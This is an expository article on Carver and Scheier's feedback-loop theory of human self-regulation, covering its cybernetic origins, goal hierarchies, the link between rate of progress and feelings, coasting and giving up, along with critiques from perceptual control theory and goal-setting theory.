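# Carver and Scheier's control theory of self-regulation as a model of goal-directed agency

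## What is a feedback loop, and how did it enter the psychology of behavior?

The psychologists Charles Carver, of the University of Miami, and Michael Scheier, of Carnegie Mellon University, developed a theory of self-regulation, or how people steer their own behavior by their goals. They hold that human behavior is a continual movement toward some mentally represented conditions and away from others, and that feedback loops produce this movement. Their fullest statement of the theory is the book *On the Self-Regulation of Behavior* (1998). The theory addresses the old puzzle of how a physical system, whether a brain or a machine, can act for the sake of a goal when the goal is usually a state that does not exist yet and so cannot cause anything. A system with a feedback loop can do this because it already holds a specification of the goal, compares what it senses with that specification,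 and acts on the difference.

### The parts of the loop

In *Principles of Feedback Control*, Carver and Scheier (1998, ch. 2) describe the negative feedback loop as a system of four elements, all of which are present in a household thermostat. The *input function* is the thermometer, which senses the room's temperature. The *reference value* is the setting on the dial, say 20 degrees. The *comparator* finds the difference between the two, called the *discrepancy*. The *output function* is the heating, which runs according to the discrepancy. The heating warms the room and the thermometer senses the change, which closes the loop. Engineers call the feedback negative because the output acts to reduce the discrepancy.

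An open window or a cold night also changes the room's temperature. Outside influences like these are called *disturbances*. The thermostat works without sensors for windows or weather because its thermometer measures the drop in temperature, whatever the cause.

*Self-Regulation Processes and Health* (Rasmussen, Wrosch and colleagues, 2006), which Carver and Scheier co-wrote, applies the same scheme to people. Perception is the input function, a goal is the reference value, and behavior, or sometimes a mental or bodily response, is the output. The output stays the same unless comparing the perception with the goal shows a difference, in which case the output changes to reduce it. This is why the loop is called a *discrepancy-reducing loop*.

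Carver and Scheier state their theory in words, without equations. A little algebra is still useful as an illustration of what such a loop does. Suppose that the heating works in proportion to the discrepancy (most household thermostats simply switch on and off). Let *p* be the sensed temperature, *r* the reference value, *K* the strength of correction, and *d* the disturbance, here the temperature the room would have with no heating at all. The heating adds *K*(*r* − *p*) degrees, so *p* = *K*(*r* − *p*) + *d*. Solving for *p* gives the steady state:

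*p* = (*Kr* + *d*) / (1 + *K*)

With *r* = 20, *K* = 9 and *d* = 10, the room settles at (180 + 10)/10 = 19 degrees. If it gets colder outside and *d* drops to 0, the room settles at 180/10 = 18 degrees. The 10-degree drop outside lowers the room temperature by only 1 degree because the heating now adds 18 degrees instead of 9. In general, a disturbance has only 1/(1 + *K*) of the effect it would have without the feedback. The room never reaches 20 degrees in this example, since with no discrepancy there would be no heat. A stronger correction narrows the gap, so with *K* = 99 the two temperatures are 19.9 and 19.8 degrees.

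William Powers, who came to psychology from physics and engineering, derived a more general version of this relation. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he treats an organism and its surroundings as two halves of one loop and calculates how far a disturbance can shift what the organism senses. In his laboratory, practiced subjects used a stick to control a bar of light on a screen while a computer added a slowly varying random disturbance. The strength of correction, estimated from their movements, was typically at least 30. By the formula above, a loop with a strength of 30 leaves about 3% of a disturbance uncorrected.

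A feedback loop that corrects errors strongly can overshoot its goal if it acts too quickly. With the room at 10 degrees and the heating off, a device that applied the whole computed correction at once would add 9 × 10 = 90 degrees, sense a room at 100, apply 720 degrees of cooling, and swing further with every step. Powers shows that the loop settles if the output moves only part of the way toward its computed value at each step. The best share is 1/(1 + *K*), here one tenth: the heating rises from 0 to 9 degrees and the room reaches 19 in a single step. At twice that share, the room swings between 10 and 28 degrees indefinitely.

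### From anti-aircraft fire to psychology

Engineers used negative feedback in steam-engine governors long before anyone proposed it as an explanation of purpose. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces this broader use of the idea to the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior as behavior by systems that reduce the gap between a current and an intended state.

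Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, extended this idea to machines, animals and people. Their case for purpose begins with voluntary movement. A person who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose, and the muscles follow without separate commands. Some machines have purposes in a comparable sense. A clock runs in an orderly way but moves toward no final condition, whereas a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does. They reserved the word "teleological" for behavior controlled by error, meaning the difference between the present state and the final one. They thought teleology had fallen into disrepute because people believed it required a cause that comes after its effect. Behavior controlled by error requires no such cause, because the error signal exists in the present.

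Rosenblueth and colleagues took their most striking evidence from medicine. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum is asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the glass swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. A machine that overshoots its target and then overcorrects fails in the same way. From this resemblance, without any measurements, they suggested that the cerebellum mainly serves to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

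The essay also left two gaps. First, it classifies some acts as purposeful even though they involve no correction along the way. A snake, for example, may strike at a frog too fast for anything it sees during the strike to alter the movement. Second, its definition relies on what an observer can see. Behavior counts as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and the method deliberately leaves out the internal structure of the thing observed. Philosophers later objected to treating organisms as black boxes. The psychologists' four-part loop is a stronger claim than the one made in 1943 because it describes what is inside the box.

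Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) turned the idea into a field, which he defined as the science of communication and control. According to Pickering, the book added the flow and processing of information on which feedback depends, along with links to computing, psychology and psychiatry. It also contained a diagram that Powers judged to have misled a generation of life scientists. The diagram showed no disturbances, and an arrow marked "input" entered the comparator from outside. In an engineered device this arrow stands for the reference value, which a user sets, but psychologists read it as a stimulus reaching the senses, and so mistook the goal for a cause in the environment.

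Behaviorism, the dominant school in American psychology at the time, explained behavior by connections between stimulus and response, modeled on the reflex. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) proposed a different basic unit, the TOTE (test, operate, test, exit). *Information Processing Theory (G. Miller)* gives the usual example of hammering a nail. A person tests whether the nail is flush with the surface, strikes if it is not, tests again, and stops when it is. A comparison between the nail and a plan governs the next blow. The book thus used feedback to explain how knowledge and plans turn into action, and Bloom dates the present-day cognitivist perspective in psychology from it. Unlike a thermostat, which goes on regulating for as long as it has power, the TOTE comes to an end, and this difference matters later.

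Powers supplied the continuous version. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, reprints a 1973 *Science* article that places the reference value inside the organism and treats the senses as the input. On this account, a goal is a physical signal in the nervous system, and behavior keeps perception close to it. Powers also added a test for finding out what a system controls. Suppose an observer guesses that a soldier at attention is keeping one arm vertical. A sideways force of 1 kilogram should raise a passive arm by about 30 degrees. If the arm moves only 1 degree, something is opposing the push, which is evidence that the arm's position is under control. In the formula above, a thirtieth of the expected effect corresponds to a *K* of about 29. With this test, psychologists could attribute a goal to the soldier without asking about it, but only after someone had guessed the right variable.

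The same reasoning yields predictions about the behaviorists' own experiments. If an animal receives one pellet of food for every *n* presses of a lever and keeps its rate of food intake at a reference value, it must press twice as fast when *n* doubles. Free pellets should slow the pressing, and should stop it once they alone supply the reference amount. Powers reports that laboratory observations match both predictions. The analysis explains why an animal that already controls its food presses faster or slower but, as Powers notes, it does not deal with how the animal learned to press the lever.

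Many psychologists were unimpressed by the feedback model. In 1960 the president of the Society of Engineering Psychologists called it a greatly oversimplified description of certain restricted aspects of human behavior, and an analogy at best. Powers replied that automatic controllers had imitated people, since engineers designed them to take over human tasks, such as holding a meter reading steady, and had to study the human controller first. His historical point is fair, but it establishes only that people control things, which the critics hardly denied. Experiments would be needed to show whether people do so with a comparator and a reference signal.

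### Mirrors and the comparator

Carver and Scheier (1998), in *Discrepancy-Reducing Feedback Processes in Behavior*, credit Miller, Galanter and Pribram as the first to argue that feedback matters in large-scale human behavior. They count themselves in "a second generation" of psychologists who find the idea plausible. They drew more specifically on Powers for the arrangement of loops in a hierarchy, writing in 1982 that "it is on his reasoning that we now build" (quoted in *Psychology*, a page by IAPCT, the international association for Powers's theory).

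Carver and Scheier, however, came to feedback through social psychology, from research on what happens when people turn their attention to themselves. In 1972 Shelley Duval and Robert Wicklund published a theory of objective self-awareness. As Ross (2011) summarizes it, anything that reminds people of themselves as objects, such as a mirror, an audience or a camera, leads them to evaluate themselves, and those who fall short of their standards either adjust their behavior or leave the situation. According to Sedikides (1992), they do so to escape the sadness they feel when they notice that they have fallen short.

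Carver tested part of this in the 1970s. He used questionnaires to select people who condoned or opposed punishment and gave them the role of teacher in a sham learning experiment. The teachers chose the strength of the electric shocks that would punish a learner's wrong answers. The learner was a man working with the experimenter. Carver told all the teachers to follow their own attitudes in choosing, and half of them chose with a mirror present. Those who condoned punishment chose stronger shocks than those who opposed it only when the mirror was present. A second experiment produced the same pattern.

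The mirror brought each group's behavior into line with that group's own standard. If it had only excited people, or only made them cautious, it would have shifted both groups in the same direction and created no difference between them. However, the instruction to follow one's attitude made the standard prominent for everybody, so the experiment does not show how far self-attention would guide people who had no standard in mind.

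Another experiment of the period, by Diener and Wallbom, found that a mirror made people less likely to cheat on an intelligence test. The standard is harder to identify here, because the participants may have thought of a social rule, a private conviction, or how they would look to others. Any of these could serve as the reference value in a feedback loop, so the result doesn't show which one the participants used.

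Carver and Scheier interpreted such findings as the work of a comparator. The mirror directs attention to the person's present behavior, which supplies the sensed condition, and the attitude or rule supplies the reference value. Behavior then shifts toward the reference value, as the output of a discrepancy-reducing loop should. In this view, self-attention in the presence of a relevant standard is the comparison itself. Duval and Wicklund had proposed that a bad feeling drives people to conform, whereas in a loop the discrepancy is enough to alter the output. Carver and Scheier later gave feeling a separate loop. The experiments fit their account but don't require it, because they recorded what people did and not whether they felt bad first.

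Later research gives some reason for caution about using mirrors to raise self-awareness. *The Mirror Effect*, a preregistered replication with 150 participants, tested a different finding, that people recognize words related to suicide more quickly when they see themselves in a mirror. The planned analyses showed no such effect. The effect appeared only when the researchers excluded extreme observations, and a further test could not establish that it was absent. This is not direct evidence about whether mirrors make people follow their standards, but it shows that another effect claimed for them is fragile.

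Carver and Scheier published the main statements of their theory over almost two decades. Their book *Attention and Self-Regulation* appeared in 1981, and *Control theory* (Carver and Scheier, 1982) offered the approach as a framework for personality, social, clinical and health psychology. A 1990 article set out their account of feeling, and a 1998 book brought the parts together. In a later chapter with two clinical scientists, Carver and Scheier wrote that the broad outlines of their view remained much the same after more than thirty years, while the related neuroscience and genetics had changed dramatically.

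## How do feedback loops produce goal-directed action?

A single discrepancy-reducing loop can explain how someone holds one condition steady. But people also avoid things, pursue several goals at once, and do small things for the sake of larger ones. To explain these actions, Carver and Scheier add a second kind of loop, which increases discrepancies, and arrange the loops in levels.

### Approach and avoidance

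Discrepancy-reducing loops produce approach behavior, as when a woman who gets out of breath on the stairs takes up running to get fit. The goal, or reference value, can also change over time. Parents raising a child, for example, follow a course that changes from year to year, and the loop keeps them close to it. Critics who say that feedback explains only how things stay the same overlook changing reference values.

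The *discrepancy-enlarging loop* produces avoidance. It compares the sensed condition with an *anti-goal*, a condition the person wants to get away from, and its output increases the difference between the two. One anti-goal is the feared self, the person someone is afraid of becoming, such as a heavy drinker like their father. Another is resembling a disliked group, which a person may avoid by rejecting its clothes and opinions.

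When a feedback loop increases the distance from a reference value, engineers call it positive feedback, and it has no natural resting point. Suppose a man stands 1 meter from a threat, and each step adds half his current distance from it. After ten steps he is about 58 meters away and moving farther with each step. According to Higgins (1998), Carver and Scheier regard self-regulation by a negative reference value as unstable and relatively rare.

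Avoidance also lacks a destination, because one direction away from an anti-goal is as good as another. Elliot, Schüler and colleagues (2013) likewise say that avoidance in general gives people nothing to move toward. A student who is determined not to become a lawyer has ruled out one career without choosing another.

Carver and Scheier argue that an approach loop normally constrains the avoidance loop. An animal running from a predator sees a burrow and heads for it. A teenager who rejects his parents' way of life adopts his friends' way of life. In both cases, the anti-goal starts the movement, and the goal determines its direction and where it stops.

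Carver, Lawrence and Scheier (1999), in *Self-Discrepancies and Affect*, found some indirect support for this. Participants' distance from their "ought" selves, the people they felt they should be, predicted anxiety and guilt only among those who were further from their feared selves. They concluded that avoidance dominates when the feared self is near and approach takes over when it is far away.

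The study measured feelings, not actions, and its correlations can't establish causes. It also suggests that avoidance weakens with distance, whereas in the numerical example above the push gets stronger. A discrepancy-reducing loop with "a safe distance from the threat" as its reference value might describe such cases better. That loop would stop once the person was safe. Since Carver and Scheier give no equation for how avoidance changes with distance, the finding doesn't settle which description is right.

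### The goal hierarchy

The thermostat also illustrates how one loop directs another. A man with a fever feels cold in a room at 20 degrees and turns the dial to 23. The output of his own loop has set the reference value for the heating. The thermostat still corrects for drafts and cold nights, so he only has to respond to whether he feels warm. Carver and Scheier, following William Powers, hold that loops inside a person are connected in the same way. The output of a higher loop sets the reference values of lower ones, and only the lowest loops move muscles.

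*System concepts*, such as a person's idea of the self they want to be, are at the top of the hierarchy. Below them, *principles* are values that apply across many situations. *Programs* are plans that contain decisions, and *sequences* are practiced series of movements that don't require decisions. The table shows one goal at each of these levels.

| Level | Reference value | What the person senses |
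|---|---|---|
| System concept | Being the kind of person one admires | A general sense of oneself |
| Principle | Be a considerate person | How one has been treating others |
| Program | Clear the snow from a neighbor's path | How much of the path is clear |
| Sequence | Push, lift and throw a shovelful | The stage the stroke has reached |
| Movement | A certain grip, posture and muscle tension | Pressure on the hands, strain in the back |

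When a woman who wants to be considerate sees that her neighbor is snowed in, she senses a discrepancy at the level of principles. The output at that level is a new goal, to clear the path, rather than a movement. The program for clearing it involves choices, such as fetching salt if the snow has frozen. Each choice sets off a sequence of actions, and each sequence specifies positions and muscle tensions. If the snow is wet, the lowest loops make her muscles pull harder without any new decision, but a locked gate disturbs the program, so she has to think about what to do.

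Lower loops also close their discrepancies faster. Watkins (2011), reviewing this part of the theory in *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders*, explains that a single movement takes many changes in muscle tension, and sustaining self-esteem takes more than one responsible act. Changes in the highest loops are therefore rare and hard to see, but they alter all the loops below.

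The hierarchy gives people several ways to reach the same goal. The woman could also drive her neighbor to the shops. In Watkins's example, someone who is failing to write a poem can turn to music if the goal is to be creative, but has no alternative if the goal is the poem itself. One act can also serve several goals, as when shoveling provides exercise and maintains good relations with the neighbor. This is useful because, as DeYoung (2014) points out in *Cybernetic Big Five Theory*, people perceive, compare and plan in parallel but can rarely carry out two actions at once.

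Goals can conflict even when they serve the same higher-level goal. "Always tell the truth" and "don't upset other people" both follow from being considerate, but they conflict when a neighbor asks for an opinion of his ugly new fence. Reducing the discrepancy for one goal then enlarges it for the other. Watkins explains that thinking at the higher level can resolve the conflict, because the person may find a different way to be considerate or see which rule matters more here. In Powers's theory, lasting conflicts of this kind cause psychological distress.

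In Carver and Scheier's account, the level that has a person's attention is the highest one in control at that moment, so the ideal self does not direct every act. A woman absorbed in clearing one path may throw the snow across another neighbor's drive. She completes the program but violates the principle behind it, and may realize this only later. Attention tends to move to a lower level when an action becomes difficult. A man locking his door may think of what he is doing as securing the house until the key sticks, and then as turning a key.

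In later work, Carver and Scheier suggested that a cue can trigger a sequence of actions without any higher loop. People pick up a $10 bill from the ground, or frown at someone they dislike, before forming any plan. This makes the theory more realistic but also looser, because an observer has to establish whether an act serves a higher goal before using the hierarchy to explain it.

### Evidence on monitoring and hierarchy

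If action depends on comparing the present condition with a goal, people who check their progress more often should get closer to their goals. Harkin and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, a meta-analysis of 138 experiments with 19,951 participants. Each experiment randomly assigned people to a program that encouraged them to monitor their progress or to a control condition.

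The programs increased monitoring by 1.98 standard deviations on average and improved goal attainment by 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.40 puts about 66% of the monitoring group above the control group's average. The increase in monitoring statistically accounted for at least part of the improvement. The effect on attainment was larger when people physically recorded their progress, and when they reported it or made it public.

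These results are evidence about the input function and the comparator. Because assignment was random, the programs probably caused the improvement. The mirror experiments of the 1970s could show a causal effect only on brief laboratory tasks. The large increase in checking produced a much smaller improvement, as would happen in a loop if people often noticed a discrepancy but lacked the means to reduce it. The benefit of going public is harder to attribute to the loop, since it may come from a wish to look good.

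The meta-analysis doesn't test the hierarchy or the avoidance loop, and its results also fit rival theories. Locke (1991), in *Goal Theory vs. Control Theory*, reports that goals and feedback together improve performance more than either does alone. Locke explains this without a control loop, arguing that feedback provides information that people judge against their goal.

*The Structure of Goals* (2011), a thesis from North Dakota State University, comes closer to testing the hierarchy. Its two studies measured how far each person's goals formed a hierarchy in terms of their intrinsic and extrinsic properties (roughly, whether people pursue the goals for their own sake or for outside rewards). In the first study, frustrating events were less likely to increase the urge to quit in people with hierarchical goals. In the second, negative feedback about progress harmed only people whose goals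 were not hierarchical.

Both results fit the idea that a higher goal keeps people going when they have trouble with a lower one. But they don't establish the theory's specific claim that the output of one loop sets the reference value of another. The measure also combined hierarchy with the kind of motivation behind the goals, and either could have protected people from discouragement. And if some people's goals are barely hierarchical, which is an assumption of the studies, then hierarchy depends partly on the person, whereas Carver and Scheier present it as the general structure of human action.

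### Does every loop have a goal?

DeYoung uses the word "goal" broadly. He defines a cybernetic system as one that contains one or more goals or reference values, receives feedback about its movement toward them, and adjusts its behavior accordingly. The goals need not be conscious, so a thermostat meets this definition, with the setting on the dial as its goal.

In a 2018 reply to DeYoung and Robert Krueger, Carver accepted talk of goals but held that some feedback loops have no represented goal. For example, more rabbits feed more foxes, which eat more rabbits, and the two populations can keep each other within limits although nothing in the forest represents the right number of either. DeYoung's definition of cybernetics would exclude the forest because it has no reference value.

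Whether a thermostat has a goal on Carver's view depends on what counts as representing one. The dial is a separate part that stands for a temperature, and someone can turn it from 20 to 23 degrees without changing anything else, so in a modest sense the thermostat represents its goal. If a represented goal must be mental, the thermostat has a reference value but no goal. Locke takes the stricter position that machines have no goals of their own, because people install the mechanisms that regulate them.

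The broad definition makes goals easy to find, but it leaves out much of what distinguishes people from thermostats. Unlike a thermostat, a person can revise their own goals. In Carver and Scheier's theory, higher-level loops make these revisions, so the explanation of human purpose depends heavily on the hierarchy of loops.

### Reducing discrepancies or creating them

Locke, whose goal-setting theory grew out of experiments on work performance, argues that Carver and Scheier have the order of events backward. In his view, action begins when people create a discrepancy by choosing a goal, and they reduce it afterward. He quotes the psychologist Albert Bandura, who observed that people who reach a standard generally set themselves a higher one. For example, a runner who finishes 10 kilometers in 60 minutes might then try for 55. If her main motive were to remove discrepancies, Locke argues,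 she could lower her goal to match her last performance, or have no goals at all.

The hierarchy of goals can explain why people set harder targets after meeting easier ones. Suppose a runner meets her target with a time of 60 minutes but also wants to become a good athlete. Her time doesn't satisfy that higher goal, so the higher loop sets a harder target for the lower one. This creates a discrepancy between her time and her new target, but working to close it also reduces the discrepancy between her current ability and being a good athlete. She doesn't switch to a slower target because that would leave her no closer to the higher goal.

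Locke anticipates this reply and says that it only pushes the problem back a step. He is partly right, because even if a higher goal explains each new target, something must still explain the highest goal, which has no loop above it. Locke considers three possible sources and rejects two of them, social conditioning and inborn goals. He agrees that people need goal hierarchies to live, but thinks this contradicts the idea that their basic aim is to get rid of tension.

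That last step is weaker, because Carver and Scheier deny that their theory is about reducing tension. A loop works by reducing a discrepancy, but that reduction need not be what the person wants. The runner, for example, wants to be an athlete.

Powers's theory partly explains where goals come from. People develop the higher levels as they grow up, and a trial-and-error process called reorganization changes their goals when conflicts persist. This describes how top goals might change, but explaining why one person ends up devoted to justice and another to money requires a separate account of needs, upbringing and culture. Locke concludes that a theory which takes goals as given cannot be a general theory of motivation. His criticism is fair for goals at the top of the hierarchy, but much less convincing for lower goals, whose origins the theory does explain.

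Bandura and Locke returned to the argument in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003), an article mainly about whether self-confidence increases or reduces effort. They say that people create discrepancies by taking on challenges and then work to reduce those discrepancies, so they accept discrepancy reduction as half of the process. The two sides still disagree about why people raise their goals. On the hierarchical account, the runner should stop setting harder targets once she feels she is a good enough athlete. If people keep raising their targets even when they have met every higher goal, Bandura and Locke have the better explanation.

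### Behavior or perception

Followers of William Powers accept the loop but think that Carver and Scheier, among others, have misunderstood it. In their *perceptual control theory*, behavior is only the means by which organisms control what they perceive. Mansell (2011), in *Control of Perception Should be Operationalized as a Fundamental Property*, gives the example of keeping one's balance. On rocky ground in a strong wind, a walker's muscles have to contract differently from moment to moment to hold the sense of being upright constant, so anyone who looked for regularity in the muscle movements would miss their purpose.

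In her unpublished 1994 paper *Control Theory: A New Direction for Psychology*, Mary Powers, a longtime advocate of the theory, names Carver and Scheier as the first of several psychologists who distorted it while bringing it into the mainstream. Her list of errors, however, comes from a 1993 article by another psychologist, Todd Nelson. It includes the ideas that the brain sends muscles the commands for an appropriate action, that other people can impose standards from outside, and that the comparator works only intermittently, with the loop switching off once perception matches the goal. She replies that the brain specifies perceptions, that people decide whether to adopt an outside standard as their own, and that comparison never stops.

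Not all of these charges apply to Carver and Scheier, whose loop takes perception as its input. But in *Goals and Behavior*, the fifth chapter of their 1998 book, they write of adjusting behavior to match goals, wording that Mary Powers rejects. The difference can matter in practice if the considerate woman goes out with her shovel and finds that somebody else has cleared the path. If her goal was to see the path clear, she can go home. If her goal was to shovel, her discrepancy remains. If she wanted to see herself as considerate, she may look for another favor to do. An observer who records only the shoveling cannot tell which of these goals she has.

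Mary Powers also accuses psychologists of turning a working model into a metaphor. She argues that a control model contains actual quantities and produces behavior when run. Researchers had fitted such models to individuals tracking a moving target on a computer, and the models matched the same people's performance on a different track a year or more later. She mentions correlations of 0.997, which behavioral scientists tended to dismiss as trivial. A simulated arm with three levels of control followed a randomly moving object smoothly, without calculating its movements in advance.

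Carver and Scheier have nothing comparable to the successes that Mary Powers describes, and they present feedback control largely as a guide to thinking. But those successes are all at the lower levels of the hierarchy. She says that researchers intend to study personality and social life with the same rigor, but on those subjects her side also had mostly verbal accounts. Nobody had measured how considerate a person perceives herself to be nearly as precisely as the position of a dot on a screen.

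Carver and Scheier's looser version of control theory also led readers to Powers's stricter one. In *Understanding control and utilizing Control Theory*, Mansell (2009) recalls that he first met the theory in Carver and Scheier's 1982 article, which had influenced a leading cognitive model of social phobia, and only later read Powers's original book. He found a fuller theory there that specified the mechanisms, and he went on to use it in psychotherapy.

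## What do feelings, shifting priorities and giving up do?

The loops described so far would work equally well in someone who felt nothing. To explain feelings, Carver and Scheier add another feedback loop, which runs alongside the one that guides action and monitors its progress. They also use this loop to explain why people switch goals and sometimes give up.

### The rate of progress

Carver and Scheier (1998), in *Control Processes and Affect*, explain good and bad feelings by the *rate of progress* toward a goal, or how fast a discrepancy is shrinking. This rate, which they also call velocity, is the input to the second loop. The loop's reference value, the criterion, is the rate that the person wants, needs or expects. Progress faster than the criterion feels good, slower progress feels bad, and progress that matches it produces no particular feeling.

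Suppose two novelists each write 10 pages a day. The first has a criterion of 8 pages a day and the second has a criterion of 12. If *v* is the rate of progress and *c* is the criterion, the feeling has the same sign as *v* − *c*. For the first novelist the difference is 10 − 8 = +2, so she feels good about her work. For the second it is 10 − 12 = −2, so he feels bad about his. The number of pages left doesn't affect the result, so she can feel good with 300 pages to go while he feels bad with 20.

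Engineers often combine two loops in this way so that a device responds quickly without overshooting. A driver approaching a stop line, for example, can slow down smoothly by watching both speed and distance, but will tend to brake too late if watching only the distance.

The second loop applies to avoidance as well as approach, but the feelings differ:

| | Progress above the criterion | Progress below the criterion |
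|---|---|---|
| Approaching a goal | Eagerness, excitement, elation | Frustration, anger, sadness |
| Avoiding an anti-goal | Relief, contentment | Fear, guilt, anxiety |

Anger is in the first row because it arises when something blocks the way to a goal. Depressed feeling is harder to place because, as Carver noted in 2018, it follows both losing something desired and discovering that a punishment is inescapable. He suspected that these are two subtly different experiences.

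The criterion shifts with experience, because people who keep exceeding it come to expect more of themselves and people who keep falling short gradually come to expect less. If the second novelist's criterion moves a tenth of the way toward his actual pace each day, the gap of 2 pages shrinks to just under 1 page in a week, and his bad feeling fades even though he writes no faster. This would explain why steady success stops being exciting. It also makes the theory harder to test, because anyone who hasn't measured the criterion can explain an unexpected feeling by supposing that it has moved.

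### Evidence on progress and feeling

Hsee and Abelson (1991), in *Velocity Relation*, arrived at a similar idea independently. Earlier research had linked satisfaction to the level of an outcome and its distance from a reference level, and they added the speed at which the outcome changes. They asked people to compare imaginary outcomes, such as rising from the 30th to the 70th percentile of a class in three weeks or in six. People expected the faster rise to be more satisfying. They also preferred rising to a high position over having always held one. These choices show what people expect to find satisfying, which may differ from what they would feel.

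Lawrence, Carver and Scheier (2002) measured mood during a task. The task was ambiguous, so participants had to rely on the experimenters' false feedback to judge how they were doing. Some saw their scores improve from block to block, some saw them decline, and others saw no overall change. In the last block everybody received the same score, 50% correct. Compared with people whose scores had stayed level, the improvers' mood rose and the decliners' mood fell. Since all of them finished at the same distance from a perfect score, that distance can't explain the difference in mood. But the experimenters did not set or measure each person's criterion, and the improvers may simply have felt better because they expected even higher scores.

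Mak (2014), in *Velocity Feedback*, objects that most research on velocity has relied on false feedback of this kind and reveals little about performance. Mak also points out that the rate itself is ambiguous. Someone who improves from 20 points to 30 on the way to 200 has raised their score by 50% but closed only about 6% of the gap. The same progress may seem fast or slow depending on whether the person compares it with their starting score or with the distance to the goal, and the theory needs to specify which rate the second loop senses.

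Distance from the goal seems to affect feelings too. *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction*, a questionnaire study, found that both the level of an outcome and its rate of change contributed to satisfaction. Rate counted for more when the questions described outcomes in terms of change, or when people controlled the outcomes themselves. In two later studies, rate of change predicted people's reactions even after accounting for distance from the goal, and the effect of each on satisfaction depended on the other. A strict version of the theory, in which feeling depends only on the rate, is therefore probably wrong, at least for satisfaction.

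The criterion does seem to matter, however. In *Reconsidering the Trade-off between Speed and Accuracy*, 92 people completed a simulated work task at the same actual speed, but the experimenters varied how participants interpreted their progress. Those who felt slow were more frustrated, as the theory predicts. Frustration was associated with lower accuracy, so people may do the task worse even if a bad feeling makes them try harder.

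Forgas and Vargas object more broadly that Carver and Scheier neglect feelings as a cause of goals and plans. For example, a man who is gloomy because of the weather may set an easier target before he has made any progress. The second loop explains feelings that result from progress, but a full theory would also have to explain how feelings with other causes, like this gloom, enter the loop.

### Coasting and changing priorities

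If good and bad feelings are error signals, the loop should act to remove both. A car's cruise control gives the engine less fuel when the car goes faster than the set speed. Similarly, a person who is ahead of the criterion should ease off, or *coast*, and the good feeling should fade. This is surprising, because one might expect people who enjoy their progress to keep up their pace.

In 2003 Carver proposed that coasting helps people manage several goals at once. He followed the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon in treating a bad feeling as a signal to give a neglected goal higher priority. In Carver's account, a good feeling signals that a goal can do with less attention for now. The novelist who is 2 pages ahead of her criterion can spend the afternoon on her overdue tax return. Her novel will progress more slowly than it could, but she will do well enough at both tasks, which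 Simon called satisficing. In 2015 Carver restated the benefit as reaching goals without using more effort than they need.

Fulford, Johnson and colleagues, including Carver, looked for coasting in everyday life in *Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit* (2010). Twelve people with bipolar disorder, all in remission, and 12 people with no history of mood disorder each chose three goals, such as spending an hour a day with a son. Three times a day for 21 days, they rated their effort and progress since the last report and the progress they expected by the next, on scales from 0 to 4. The researchers subtracted expected from actual progress and checked whether effort rose or fell in the following period.

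For each point of progress beyond expectations, effort later fell by 0.50 points in the group without mood disorder, compared with 0.19 in the bipolar group. The researchers had predicted this difference because people with bipolar disorder tend to pursue goals intensely, and success can precede mania. If they don't ease off after doing well, their effort might keep increasing. The more intuitive prediction, that people try harder after falling behind, held for the sample as a whole. But among those without mood disorder, effort rose by 0.16 points for each point of shortfall, which was not quite statistically significant.

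The calculation may mistake ordinary variation in effort for the effect of a feedback loop. People usually put in more effort than normal on an unusually productive morning, and their effort would probably return to normal in the afternoon anyway. For the same reason, they could seem to push after a bad morning. Fulford and colleagues also measured expectations rather than feelings, so their results can't show that good feelings cause coasting.

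Thürmer, Scheier and Carver addressed both problems in two experiments, reported in *On the mechanics of goal striving*. Participants decided whether strings of letters were words, and could earn a bonus by reaching a target number of correct answers and a target number of fast ones. Halfway through, they received randomly assigned feedback that they were above or below target on one of the two goals. Those told they were ahead on a goal then did worse on it and better on the other. The first experiment showed that positive feedback improved people's feelings, and the second showed that feelings helped cause the shift in performance.

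The second experiment is especially important because speed and accuracy trade off. A participant who believes the speed bonus is safe has a good reason to slow down and be careful, whatever they feel. Coasting may also be easier to produce with two competing goals and a fixed bonus than with a goal that has no upper limit, such as becoming a better writer.

Other findings fit the theory less well. Louro, Pieters and Zeelenberg (2007) found that when people were close to a goal, good feelings led them to reduce their effort and turn to another goal, but good feelings had the opposite effect when the goal was far away. Effort also tends to increase as a goal gets nearer, whereas a loop that responds in proportion to the discrepancy would reduce effort as the discrepancy shrank. Becker and van der Pligt (2015), in *Forcing your luck*, observed this increase in the laboratory and on a television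 game show, even though chance determined the outcome. The theory could explain the increase if people's criterion rises toward the end, but researchers would have to measure that rise independently.

*Building momentum*, a computational study of persistence, seems to contradict coasting more directly. It defines a goal's momentum as the progress so far multiplied by the current rate of progress, and proposes that people persist more when momentum is high. With 6 units of progress, doubling the rate from 1 to 2 units a day doubles momentum from 6 to 12. The novelist should then be less willing to leave her book when it is going well. Both ideas could be true if fast progress makes people less likely to abandon a goal but also lets them work less hard at it. A direct test would raise only the expected pace, keeping progress and its rate the same. Coasting theory predicts that effort would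 rise, while the momentum formula, which doesn't include expected pace, predicts no change.

### Confidence, doubt and giving up

According to *Expectancies and Disengagement*, a chapter of Carver and Scheier's 1998 book, the mechanism that produces good and bad feelings also produces a vague sense of confidence or doubt. When people run into difficulty, they may stop to consider whether they are likely to succeed. Their answer, or *expectancy*, depends partly on how things are going and partly on memory, so a novelist who has finished five books can dismiss a bad week more easily than a beginner can.

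Confidence leads to renewed effort, and sufficient doubt leads to *disengagement*. People can disengage by trying less hard or by leaving. If they can't leave, they may disengage mentally, like a student who daydreams through an exam. In *Disengagement*, Carver and Scheier (1998) also describe a limited form, in which someone replaces a goal with a less demanding one. The slower novelist might settle for a collection of short stories.

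Giving up is hard to explain with discrepancy-reducing loops, since a thermostat keeps heating even if the room never gets warm enough. In the theory, slow progress also has two opposite effects. It feels bad, which prompts more effort, but it also creates doubt, which eventually ends the effort. Carver and Scheier described the shift from trying harder to giving up with the cusp model from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how gradual changes produce sudden jumps.

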